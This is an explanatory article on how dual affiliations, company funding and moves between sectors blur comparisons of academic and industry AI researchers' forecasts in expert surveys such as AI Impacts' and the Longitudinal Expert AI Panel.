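# Dual Affiliations and the Blurred Line Between Academic and Industry AI Researchers

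## Why surveys compare academic and industry AI researchers

Universities and companies produce most artificial intelligence (AI) research. Journalists, officials and other researchers often survey people in both to compare their views on how fast the technology will advance or how much harm it may do. "Sector" here means the kind of institution a researcher works for, and the "sector gap" is the difference between the typical forecasts of industry and academic respondents. Measuring the gap requires assigning every respondent to one sector, but many fit neither sector well, such as professors with company posts, doctoral students funded by company grants, and scientists who changed sectors a year ago.

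### What an expert survey is

In an expert survey of AI forecasts, people who work on the subject estimate when AI systems will reach certain abilities and how likely various consequences are. One long-running example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers of the 2023 round wrote to every author they could reach from a fixed set of leading publication venues, so they did not have to judge for themselves who counts as an expert.

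AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) invited researchers who had published in any of five conferences or one journal in 2022. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could take $50 or give it to charity. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a mention of risk might have drawn in people who already worried about it. The sampling frame, the list of people to invite, came from publications rather than payrolls, so a student, a professor and a company engineer who wrote a paper together all got the same email.

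The Forecasting Research Institute recruits differently for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, drawing on four communities: computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer new questions every month and are paid partly according to their accuracy. The organisers found the computer scientists through citations and highly rated conference papers, and the company staff through work on leading models or jobs at well-funded AI firms. The communities still overlap, because a scientist found through a well-cited paper may by then work at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models.

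### From single answers to a group figure

The most quoted question in the AI Impacts survey concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The organisers told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

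Half of them then gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The other half gave the chance that the machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers to these two versions of the question differed a good deal. In the raw replies listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median respondent in the first half gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median respondent in the second half gave a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40.

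To get from these replies to a single date, the organisers fit a smooth rising curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three points. Write F₁(t) for the probability that the first respondent gives to the machines' existing by year t, F₂(t) for the second respondent's, and so on up to n respondents. The group curve is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If three people give the year 2045 probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the group figure is 50% by 2045, although only one of them gave that probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% chance by 2047, based on 1,714 replies. The same method gave 2060 in the 2022 round.

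Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few respondents wrote "never", which the organisers entered as 100 million years. These entries raise the mean so much that, in Adamczewski's figures, the mean reply for a 90% chance is more than 450,000 years, while the median, the middle reply when all are ranked, is 50 years. The median is the usual alternative, and Murphy and colleagues report it for most of their questions.

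These dates depend on the wording of the question and who answered it. Grace and colleagues also asked some participants when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, which sounds similar to every task, and got 2116. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of a pool of forecasters, many of them fairly new to AI work, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. That is later than the 2047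 date from three years before, even though the target looks easier, but it doesn't show that experts changed their minds, because different people answered a different question.

One advantage of comparing sectors within a single survey is that both groups answer the same questions in the same weeks, and the organisers process their replies in the same way. Any remaining difference between the groups therefore has more to do with the people in them.

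### Why readers want the answers split by employer

Differences between academic and industry researchers can affect a survey's overall forecast date. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of respondents and nonrespondents and found that people in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. This doesn't bias the pooled date if the two sectors have similar views, but if industry researchers expect faster progress, the pooled date is later than it would have been had everyone responded.

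Surveys have also found differences when dividing respondents in other ways. People who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, whereas neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect. Respondents are harder to classify by employer than by where they took their first degree, because they can change employers or have two at once.

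The stronger reason to compare researchers by employer is that each group seems to have something the other lacks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have recently been among the most accurate, but also want to promote their work and raise money. A wider pool of researchers that includes academics is less affected by this kind of selection. *The Economist*, in an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that people making some of the grandest claims had "at least one eye on marketing".

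Readers tend to make two plausible assumptions when they compare academic and industry AI researchers. The first is that company staff see unreleased systems but profit from optimism about AI. The second is that academics are more independent but have less access to the newest models.

Only people at frontier labs can see those labs' unreleased models, but "industry" also includes researchers who improve product recommendations for retailers. Industry researchers also have less motive to exaggerate in a survey than in public. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) promised respondents anonymity and asked for their "current best guesses", and an anonymous guess does not help a company sell anything. Company staff may still sincerely lean towards early dates, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply to firms that are betting on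 it. "Optimism" can mean believing that powerful AI is near or believing that it will be safe. A company may benefit if the public holds either belief, so a commercial motive would push forecasts of speed up and forecasts of risk down, while inside knowledge would not necessarily do both.

Public statements by company leaders are poor evidence of how academic and industry researchers differ. Murphy and colleagues contrast leaders who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with a panel of experts. The average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to some of the leaders' claims. But the panel includes company staff, so the contrast is between a few very visible people and everyone else, not between sectors.

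Academics are behind on the newest models only between a system's first use inside the company and its public launch. There is some reason to think that experts in general have been too slow to anticipate AI progress. 80,000 Hours points out that the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, though it could perhaps do so in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that subject experts, and forecasters with excellent records, had underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models. Better inside information might have corrected such errors, but the 2022 respondents came from both academia and industry, and their shared error does not show whether those in companies made a smaller one.

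The independence of academics is the assumption that ties put in doubt. A tie is any link between a university researcher and a company.

### A researcher who belongs to both sides

Academic AI researchers can have four broad kinds of ties to industry: company appointments, company money, moves between the sectors, and links through students. Ines Halloran, a hypothetical professor of machine learning, could have all four without being very unusual.

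Halloran holds a permanent university chair and also works two days a week at a frontier lab, an arrangement called a dual affiliation. The lab pays her partly in shares, and a chip maker pays for her university group's computing. Before she took the chair, she spent four years at a large internet company, and she still writes papers with people there. One of her doctoral students is interning at the lab this summer, and another, who finished last year, has just joined it.

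Suppose a professor who also works part-time at an AI lab is invited to take a survey. If the organisers classify her by her main salary or the address on her papers, she is an academic. If they classify her by whether she has seen unreleased models, she belongs with the company staff. Asked for her primary affiliation, meaning the institution she regards as her main employer, she would probably name the university. Next year she may take leave to work at the lab full-time, and then she would name the lab, though her forecast might be the same.

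The usual assumptions don't describe her either. She has the inside view that academics supposedly lack, and owns shares that rise if investors believe in rapid progress. She also has a permanent post, so she can contradict the lab in public with less risk than a colleague whose whole income comes from it. Her doctoral student has no shares or permanent post, and may be hoping for a job offer in September.

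Not every tie is as strong as hers. A small research gift from a company whose models the recipient never sees may have no effect on that person's forecasts for 2045. An untied academic is a university researcher with no current or recent link to an AI company. Many readers picture such a person when they see a column of forecasts labeled "academics", but surveys seldom report untied academics separately from those like Halloran.

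### A smaller difference or a hidden one

A survey may find little difference between the sectors. Murphy and colleagues, for instance, found that the differences among their groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant. Such a result has at least two possible explanations, which are easy to confuse.

The gap between academic and industry forecasts could shrink because researchers in the two sectors have come to think more alike. Professors who work at labs share what they see there with colleagues and students, and company staff hear more academic doubt, so opinions converge. The gap could also shrink even if company staff and academics without company ties disagree as much as ever. This would happen if enough of the people counted as academics now also had company ties to move the academic average towards the industry figure.

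A hypothetical example shows how two different situations can produce the same survey result. Suppose company researchers expect high-level machine intelligence in 2040 on average and academics expect it in 2045, so the survey reports a five-year gap. In the first situation, all the academics, with or without company posts, say 2045, and a few years earlier they said 2050. In the second, half of the academics have company posts and say 2040, while the other half have none and say 2050, as they always have. A reader who concludes that the sectors have drawn closer is right in the first situation but wrong in the second, where the gap between company staff and academics without company posts is ten years.

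Forecasts from academics without industry ties, and how those forecasts have changed, can show whether academic and industry views have converged or whether affiliation labels are hiding a difference. An average for everyone at a university shows neither this group's forecasts nor how they have changed. Both explanations may also be partly true, with academics without industry ties having shifted somewhat and the labels hiding part of the remaining difference.

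Even if the views of academic and industry researchers converged, that would not prove that ties between the two groups were the cause. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between those rounds, and professors with no company ties could try it as easily as anyone else, so it may have shifted views in both groups.

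## Professors who also work for companies

Ines Halloran works two days a week at a frontier lab. Other professors take leave from their universities, consult for a fee or start their own firms, and some company scientists hold university titles without a university salary. Inside knowledge and financial stakes vary widely between these arrangements, and some are not mentioned on staff pages or in papers.

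### Forms of dual affiliation

A professor with a split appointment works part-time for both a university and a company. A professor on leave keeps her university post but stops doing some or all of its work, and the company usually employs her during the leave. A consultant keeps a full-time university job and sells advice on the side. Professors who found a company usually own shares in it, whether or not they also run it. A member of a company's board of directors oversees its managers, while a member of an advisory board only gives them advice. In the reverse case, a company scientist holds an honorary, visiting or adjunct title at a university and may give a few lectures or help supervise a student.

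Contracts vary, but the usual terms are roughly these:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Time at the company | Usual owner of the company work | Usual limits on publishing and speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split appointment | Both employers, each for its share | A fixed part of the week, from one day to four | The company, unless university money or equipment contributed | Company review of papers that draw on its data or systems |
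| Leave of absence | The company, if the leave is unpaid | All or part of the week, for a set period | The company | The same as for other company staff |
| Consulting | The university, plus a fee from the company | About one day a week | Whoever the contract names, usually the company | Confidentiality about the project |
| Founder's equity | The university, plus shares and sometimes a company salary | Anything from a few hours a week to full-time leave | The company, often with a stake or licence fee for the university | Trade secrets, and the founder's own interest in the firm |
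| Board or advisory seat | The university, plus a fee or shares | A few days a year | Rarely anything to own | Confidentiality about the company's plans |
| Honorary university title | The company | Nearly all of the week | The company | The same as for other company staff |

Only some of these arrangements are dual affiliations in the strict sense, where the professor holds a post at both the university and the company. Consultants, advisers and shareholders may have no job at the company, and they normally list only the university on their papers.

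A job title also doesn't reliably show how someone spends their time. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) quotes Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who took a joint post at DeepMind so that he could do research full-time without other academic duties. Zoubin Ghahramani was a Cambridge professor and chief scientist at Uber, and was about to go to San Francisco for the Uber job. Judging by how they spent their time, both men were more like company scientists who also held university titles than professors who did some company work.

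Ownership of an idea is hardest to settle when someone does similar research for two employers, because an idea she has on a company day may have grown out of her university work. UIDP, an association that promotes university-industry partnerships, recommends clear guidelines on when and where a professor does each job in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). A university can also claim too much of a founder's company. An investor told Matthews about a doctoral student who had given his university half of his company and found funding only after the university cut its share to 10%.

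Both contracts and tact affect what professors say in public. Ghahramani told Matthews that he had to be careful with Uber's commercially sensitive information, but that the norm in the field favoured openness. A DeepMind spokeswoman said the company did not influence whom its dual-affiliated researchers worked with elsewhere, but she did not answer a question about limits on what they could publish. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google employee, had no company post at the time. He still said he would seldom criticise a particular firm in public, because any one complaint was usually part of a larger relationship.

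Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, quotes Brad Carson, a former university president, who said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers would not let them publish. Carson did not name the firms, so his account can't be checked. But he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by staff at leading AI firms, so he has no obvious reason to invent a complaint about the industry. Such restrictions affect what professors with company ties write and say under their own names more than how they answer anonymous surveys.

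### What universities allow

Universities distinguish conflicts of commitment from conflicts of interest. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Managing Faculty Appointments and Conflicts* defines a conflict of commitment as outside activity so demanding that it interferes with university duties. A conflict of interest occurs when someone is in a position to benefit themselves or a third party at the university's expense. A professor who works four days a week for a charity may have only a conflict of commitment. One who owns shares in a university supplier may have only a conflict of interest, because owning shares takes no time away from university duties.

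The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) covers only the first. It allows professors on academic-year appointments 39 days of outside professional work a year and those on twelve-month appointments 48, or about one day a week for both. Unused days do not carry over. Academic-year professors who draw no university pay in the summer have no limit on outside workdays in those months.

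Halloran's two days a week would come to about 78 days over a nine-month academic year, twice the limit. At the University of California she would need special permission, part-time unpaid leave or a reduced appointment. If she cut her appointment to 60%, she could spend the two free days at the lab and would still have a reduced allowance of about 23 more days.

The policy also sorts outside work by how likely it is to interfere with the job. Professors need written approval in advance to take outside employment, found a company or become an executive. They can consult or join a board of directors without prior approval, but must report it at the end of the year. The limit on days applies during a paid sabbatical but not during unpaid leave, when the approval and reporting rules still apply.

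Professors with an appointment of less than 50% are exempt from both approval and reporting. A professor with a 20% appointment who works the other four days at a company therefore does not appear in the reports, while a full-time colleague who consults for a single day has to declare it. The reports list the number of days and the nature of the relationship, such as founder, consultant or shareholder, and are public records under California law. Survey organisers could in principle use them to check the company ties of respondents from the university, but the reports would omit some of the people with the strongest ties.

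Illinois is stricter about consulting. Full-time academic staff need written approval beforehand, and a professor who consults without it may also break a state law. The university lists honorary titles elsewhere, even unpaid ones, as possible conflicts if they could give another institution credit for Illinois professors' work. With very rare exceptions, it forbids a second tenured or tenure-track post at another university, but it allows company work with approval.

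Some institutions have been much stricter or much more permissive. Martin Stratmann, then president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that the society had no joint appointments because it wanted to set its own rules, including those on ethics. The computer science school at the University of Washington, in Seattle, obtained an exception to the university's leave policy so that its professors could work for nearby software companies without resigning.

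According to UIDP, the first two years of leave at Washington follow the standard policy. Professors can then apply for several kinds of longer leave, which the school reviews every year. They can take leave for up to 33% of their time indefinitely, or for up to 50% for as long as four years. After those four years, they must either go down to 33% or resign half of the university post, which lets them keep both jobs permanently. A student who works with a professor at the company gets an additional faculty adviser. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the school, said that the school had had no significant problems and that half a faculty member was better than none. He was defending his own school's policy in an article by an association to which his university belongs. According to the same article, questions about conflict of commitment come up more often than questions about intellectual property.

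### The 2018 dispute over Facebook's model

The best-known holder of a split appointment in the 2010s was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. According to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*, he became director of AI research at Facebook in late 2013 and stayed on the faculty of New York University part-time. In 2018 he spent 80% of his time at the company, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*. By then Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles and was recommending the practice, which it called dual affiliation, as a model for the field. The company said it avoided hiring too many people from any one department. LeCun argued that universities and companies complement each other because their researchers start from different assumptions and have different resources, and so choose different problems.

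Three computer science professors, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, argued in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the dual-affiliation model harmed students and held back research and innovation. The concern about students is partly about time, since a professor who spends 80% of a five-day week at a company has one day left for teaching, supervision and committees.

Other critics were more worried about the choice of research questions. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social media company might study whether users who post sad things stay on the site longer. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, said that people in an industry lab were also accountable to the company.

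Jitendra Malik, a colleague of Recht's at Berkeley, had joined Facebook's laboratory that year and spent most of his time there. He replied that researchers at the company chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on it. He added that they had more data and computing power than academics and spent less time on grant applications. He still advised students at Berkeley, but felt that he had done his share for academia after a long career there. His reply is stronger on research than on students. Even his account of research came from a senior scientist in his first year at the company, with a chair to return to, and a junior colleague might have felt less free.

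Etzioni proposed that professors split their time equally between the university and the company instead of giving the company 80%. This would give students more of their professors' time, but it would do little about his own point that a company's researchers answer to the company. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for research at universities and leave the professors there.

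The argument was still going on two years later. An interviewee in RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020), a magazine for a computer vision conference, thought dual affiliation was positive overall but had to change for universities to keep functioning fairly.

### From split posts to leave

LeCun has since changed companies but kept the professorship. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists him as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, a former chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook) and a professor at New York University. It is less clear whether split posts in general are still as common. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, writes that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta would let established academics keep at least a part-time university post. Some of the professors she interviewed had seen no change since then. Anasse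 Bari of New York University thought split posts had declined because companies now offered academics millions of dollars to work full-time. Nobody in the article gave a count, and professors at different universities may have been describing only their own departments.

Leave suits a full-time offer better than a split post does, because the company gets the professor's whole week and the professor keeps a job to return to. Many of the prominent academics whom AI companies hired in 2026 took leave. Tiku names four who were on leave that July. The economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had joined Google. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award that he would work on safety at OpenAI. OpenAI's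 chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, was already on leave from Duke University.

The technology news site The Information reported on a similar movement among computer scientists. Zhang's (张) *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of that reporting from July 2026, names four more recruits. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California took academic leave to join Google DeepMind. It was not clear whether Koyejo would continue teaching. Together, the two articles name eight professors who moved or announced a move in 2026, at least five of them on leave. Because reporters choose well-known people, these cases show that the practice exists at the top of the profession, but not how common it is among less prominent professors.

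In The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, says the frontier labs attract faculty with their computing power, their data and the prospect of valuable shares. Two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this academic year.

Whether people on leave return matters when comparing the sectors, because those who return bring what they learned back to academia, while those who stay have in effect moved to industry. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to remain in industry. Zhang reports that he thinks it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. Gonzalez is predicting the choices of others, having stayed behind himself, and most of the 2026 leaves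 are too recent to test his forecast. Leave can last for years. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, is still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins University, according to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026).

Jones's case shows how differently people can classify the same person. In July 2026, while on leave at Anthropic, he was appointed to a US Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic told Tiku that he was serving as an independent expert.

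An economist may also learn less about the future from a company job than outsiders suppose. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, said that researchers cannot tell from records of ChatGPT use whether an AI agent is about to replace a particular worker, and that they have to watch an employer redesign the work. Someone who has tried an unreleased model, however, may well have learned something about the speed of technical progress. Inside knowledge may therefore help more with survey questions about technical progress than with questions about job losses.

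### How many researchers have two affiliations

Dual affiliations are easiest to count from the addresses that authors put on their papers. *The rise of multiple institutional affiliations in academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2021) did this for 22 million scientific articles. In every discipline, at most 4.6% of authors with several affiliations listed both a company and a university, according to the summary in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025). The share of all authors must be smaller. However, more than a fifth of the observations had an unknown affiliation, and the articles came from every science, most of which have no equivalent of the frontier labs.

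Bosten and Kleinberg's own study covers natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They collected papers from the field's main conferences, workshops and journals and kept 58,687 after removing faulty records. They identified company affiliations by searching for company names and for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". Of these papers, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. The share was also higher at the most prestigious conferences than at workshops, by as much as 35% to 18%. Surveys that recruit from leading conferences therefore draw on the part of the field where company affiliations are most common.

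Bosten and Kleinberg say all of these papers contain a conflict of interest, which they define as a situation that tends to make a person's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person gives in to it. This category is too broad for counting dual affiliations. It includes 1,574 papers, or 2.68% of the total, on which every author had a company affiliation. Each of the remaining 25% may have an author with two jobs, but may equally well be a collaboration between a professor who works only for a university and an engineer who works only for a company.

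The share of papers with a company author is also very different from the share of authors who work for companies. If 100 papers have five authors each, and 30 of them have a single company author, then 30% of the papers have a company author, but company authors fill only 30 of the 500 author places, or 6%. The share of people is even lower if a few prolific scientists fill most of those 30 places.

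The number of authors per paper matters too. If each author has a probability *p* of coming from a company, independently of the others, then the share of papers with at least one company author, for papers with *k* authors, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 6%, this gives 17% for papers with three authors and 35% for papers with seven. Longer author lists could thus double the share of papers without any change in where researchers work. The true effect is smaller because company staff often write with each other, so coauthors' affiliations are not independent. Longer author lists could still explain part of the rise since 2018, but we can't tell how much from the share of papers alone.

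Counts based on the addresses on papers can also be too low, because they miss consultants, advisers and shareholders who sign only as professors. Counting people within a department avoids some of these problems. At the University of Washington's computer science school, 19 of the 75 tenured and tenure-track professors, about a quarter, had joint employment with companies such as Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia in January 2024, according to UIDP. That share is probably among the highest, given the school's location and unusually generous leave rules.

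Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018) reports on an analysis by Mattia Cattaneo, Hugo Horta and Michele Meoli of a European survey of researchers from the early 2010s. Of 7,773 researchers in all fields, 16% had a second appointment. This figure includes posts with public bodies as well as companies, so it is not an estimate of company ties in AI.

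The three economists and education researchers studied whether people with dual posts collaborate more outside academia, as universities often hope. Those with a second post in the public sector did, but those with one in the private sector collaborated less than other researchers, a statistically significant difference. Cattaneo suggested that they were more business-minded and already represented the company's side, so they had less interest in seeking out other partners. The typical academic with a private post also worked in medicine and did no teaching, and many dual posts were on short contracts, which were themselves associated with less collaboration. The study therefore cannot show that taking a company job makes a professor collaborate less, and what holds for a hospital doctor with a drug company post may not hold for a computer scientist at an AI lab. Still, it gives a reason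 to doubt that professors with company posts routinely pass on what they learn there, since those who do not teach have fewer chances to do so.

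## Company money in university AI research

University researchers often have ties to companies they have never worked for. A chip maker pays for Ines Halloran's computing, for example, and one of her doctoral students is spending the summer at a frontier lab. Company support can range from a gift for one professor's research to free use of an AI model for everyone at an institute. Most recipients work or study full-time at a university.

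### How the money reaches universities

Under a research grant, a company pays for a specific project, and its contract with the university usually sets out what the researchers will deliver and who owns the results. A company can also give the university money for a professor's work as a gift, in which case the professor owes the company nothing specific in return.

Large technology companies often hold open competitions for such gifts. Google tells applicants for its Academic Research Awards that unrestricted gifts carry no legal requirements once it has selected a project. If an award requires the use of a particular product or method, the winner must normally make the resulting software and models public. Google scores proposals partly on how well they fit its research interests, so those interests influence which projects receive even unrestricted gifts. In 2025 it supported 56 projects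 led by 84 researchers in 12 countries. Amazon announced 70 winners at 49 universities in its autumn 2025 round. According to the University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, the 2026 awards are worth $50,000 to $80,000 and go to the professor's institution as unrestricted gifts.

Some company grants go to researchers outside computer science. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program supports external research on the economic effects of AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for using the company's models.

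A named PhD fellowship pays a doctoral student's fees and living costs. Google provides $85,000 a year for up to two years in the United States and Canada, and $10,000 for one year in East Asia. The money goes through the university, and fellows do not become Google employees. Google says the award does not improve their chances of a job there, but each fellow has a mentor at the company. In 2025, Google named 255 fellows in 35 countries and gave them more than $10 million in total (Google, 2025).

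In 2025, Amazon started a larger programme for more than 100 doctoral students at nine American universities. Amazon values the programme at $68 million over two years, but $48 million of that is credit for its own cloud computing service, which leaves $20 million for the students. Amazon asked the universities to favour work on practical AI problems when they chose the students. A senior Amazon scientist meets regularly with each student.

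Fellowships can also lead to internships. UCLA's Samueli engineering school had 42 doctoral students on Amazon fellowships in a single term, and 27 of those fellowships came with an internship or the chance of one. Interns are temporary employees, usually for a summer. Google places no intellectual property restrictions on its fellows unless they intern there, when they accept the same restrictions as other interns. In a jointly supervised doctorate, the contact with the company lasts for years. A company scientist and a professor share the supervision, and the student may spend part of every week at the company.

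Companies also give away computing and access to their models. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) promised 15 research institutions $50 million in grants, computing and model access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, and up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic has also committed 10 million Canadian dollars to institutions in Canada. BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* reports that each will receive $1 million in credits, and that the company says it will not control their research direction. Most of this support is for models that any customer can pay to use, so unlike a post at a frontier lab, it does not let researchers see unreleased systems.

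Companies sometimes make agreements with whole institutions. In July 2026, Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal with a community of more than 1,500 people, announced that Anthropic would give Mila's researchers access to its models in return for access to Mila's research network and opportunities to share knowledge (Mila, 2026). Similarly, OpenAI gives grant money to the University of Michigan, which then awards it to faculty, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*.

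### Which ties outsiders can see

Google and Amazon publish the names of their fellows and award winners, and researchers usually thank a grant's sponsor at the end of a paper. Internships are harder to trace. If an intern publishes nothing under the company's address, only the intern's CV shows the job. A professor may spend a general gift over several years without connecting it to any one paper. Google's award terms also allow payment through a donor-advised fund, a charity that passes on a donor's money, so the payer may not be the company. When an institute signs an agreement for credits, the press release seldom names the people who will use them, and those people may think of the credits as just another university service.

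Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, estimated how much company funding is missing from public records. They looked for company funding on the CVs of academics who had edited social media papers for leading journals, then searched for the same funding in published papers and companies' lists of award winners. Those public sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The sample was small, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%, and AI researchers may be more or less forthcoming. Still, a count that relies on acknowledgements and award lists is likely to miss many ties.

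### AI professors at four universities

The best-known count of company ties among AI professors is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied the computer science departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They read the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in those departments, looking for ties to any of 14 companies. The 14 included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber, but not, for example, Netflix, Adobe or Oracle.

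For each professor, they recorded whether one of these companies had ever given the professor a grant or award, paid for any of their doctoral or postdoctoral training, or employed them, even as an intern, visitor or consultant. Each answer was yes, no or unknown. They classified professors as working on AI if the department's page listed it among their interests, and on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

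The results depend heavily on which ties count and on what happens to the unknowns:

| Group | Direct funding, known cases only | Direct funding, all professors | Any tie, known cases only | Any tie, all professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| AI ethics (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

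The percentages for all professors are minimums because they count everyone in the unknown group as having no tie. Only ten AI professors definitely had no tie of any kind, so if everyone in the unknown group had one, the share with a tie would be 93% instead of 56%. For direct funding, the range is 36% to 74%.

The true figures are probably lower than those for the known cases. One line on a CV can confirm that a professor once interned at Microsoft, but ruling out every tie takes a complete record, so the unknown group likely contains a disproportionate number of people without ties. However, Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, and some professors they counted as having no funding may not have listed it, which would make the figures too low.

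Abdalla and Abdalla found that 32 of 33 AI ethics professors (97%) had company ties of some kind, compared with 88% of AI professors in general. In a group of 33, that difference is about three people. The share with direct funding was the same in both groups, so the figures do not show that companies singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present tie.

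The "any tie" category includes both a professor who was an intern at IBM 15 years ago and one whose group depends on Google's money. Because the study didn't record amounts or dates, it can't show how many of the professors were untied academics, a category that allows for old links. The share of untied academics must have been at least as large as the share of professors with no tie at all.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) overstates the finding, citing it for the claim that the large majority of academic computer scientists have taken money from these companies or worked for them. The documented share was 47% of all the professors in the study, which covered only four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla warned against applying their results to academics in general, because company funding is concentrated at such universities.

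### Newer counts

Later researchers have mostly counted papers instead of professors. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a database of funders named in acknowledgements. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered. Public bodies and charities funded far more, with 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022. The conferences did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field, and the database misses any funder that a paper does not acknowledge.

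Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found a higher figure for earlier years. They selected papers from NeurIPS and two other conferences between 2015 and 2019 whose authors all gave academic addresses. Between 15% and 20% of these mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Their search was broader than a search for funders because it counted any mention of a company's name, which could include thanks to a colleague at Google for comments. The two studies also used different conferences, so the difference between their results is weak evidence of a trend.

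Counting papers can make company ties look more common than they are among researchers, just as it can for company authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked social media research for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, meaning funding, employment or joint work within the previous three to five years. They found such ties for 49% of papers but only 21% of authors. The top tenth of authors had 79% of all support, with each year of support from one company counted as one unit.

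The researchers with company ties were also among the most prominent. Almost everyone with six or more social media papers in the leading journals had a tie. If AI is similar, a survey that recruits through citations, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly does, will include more academics with company ties than one that invites every author at a conference.

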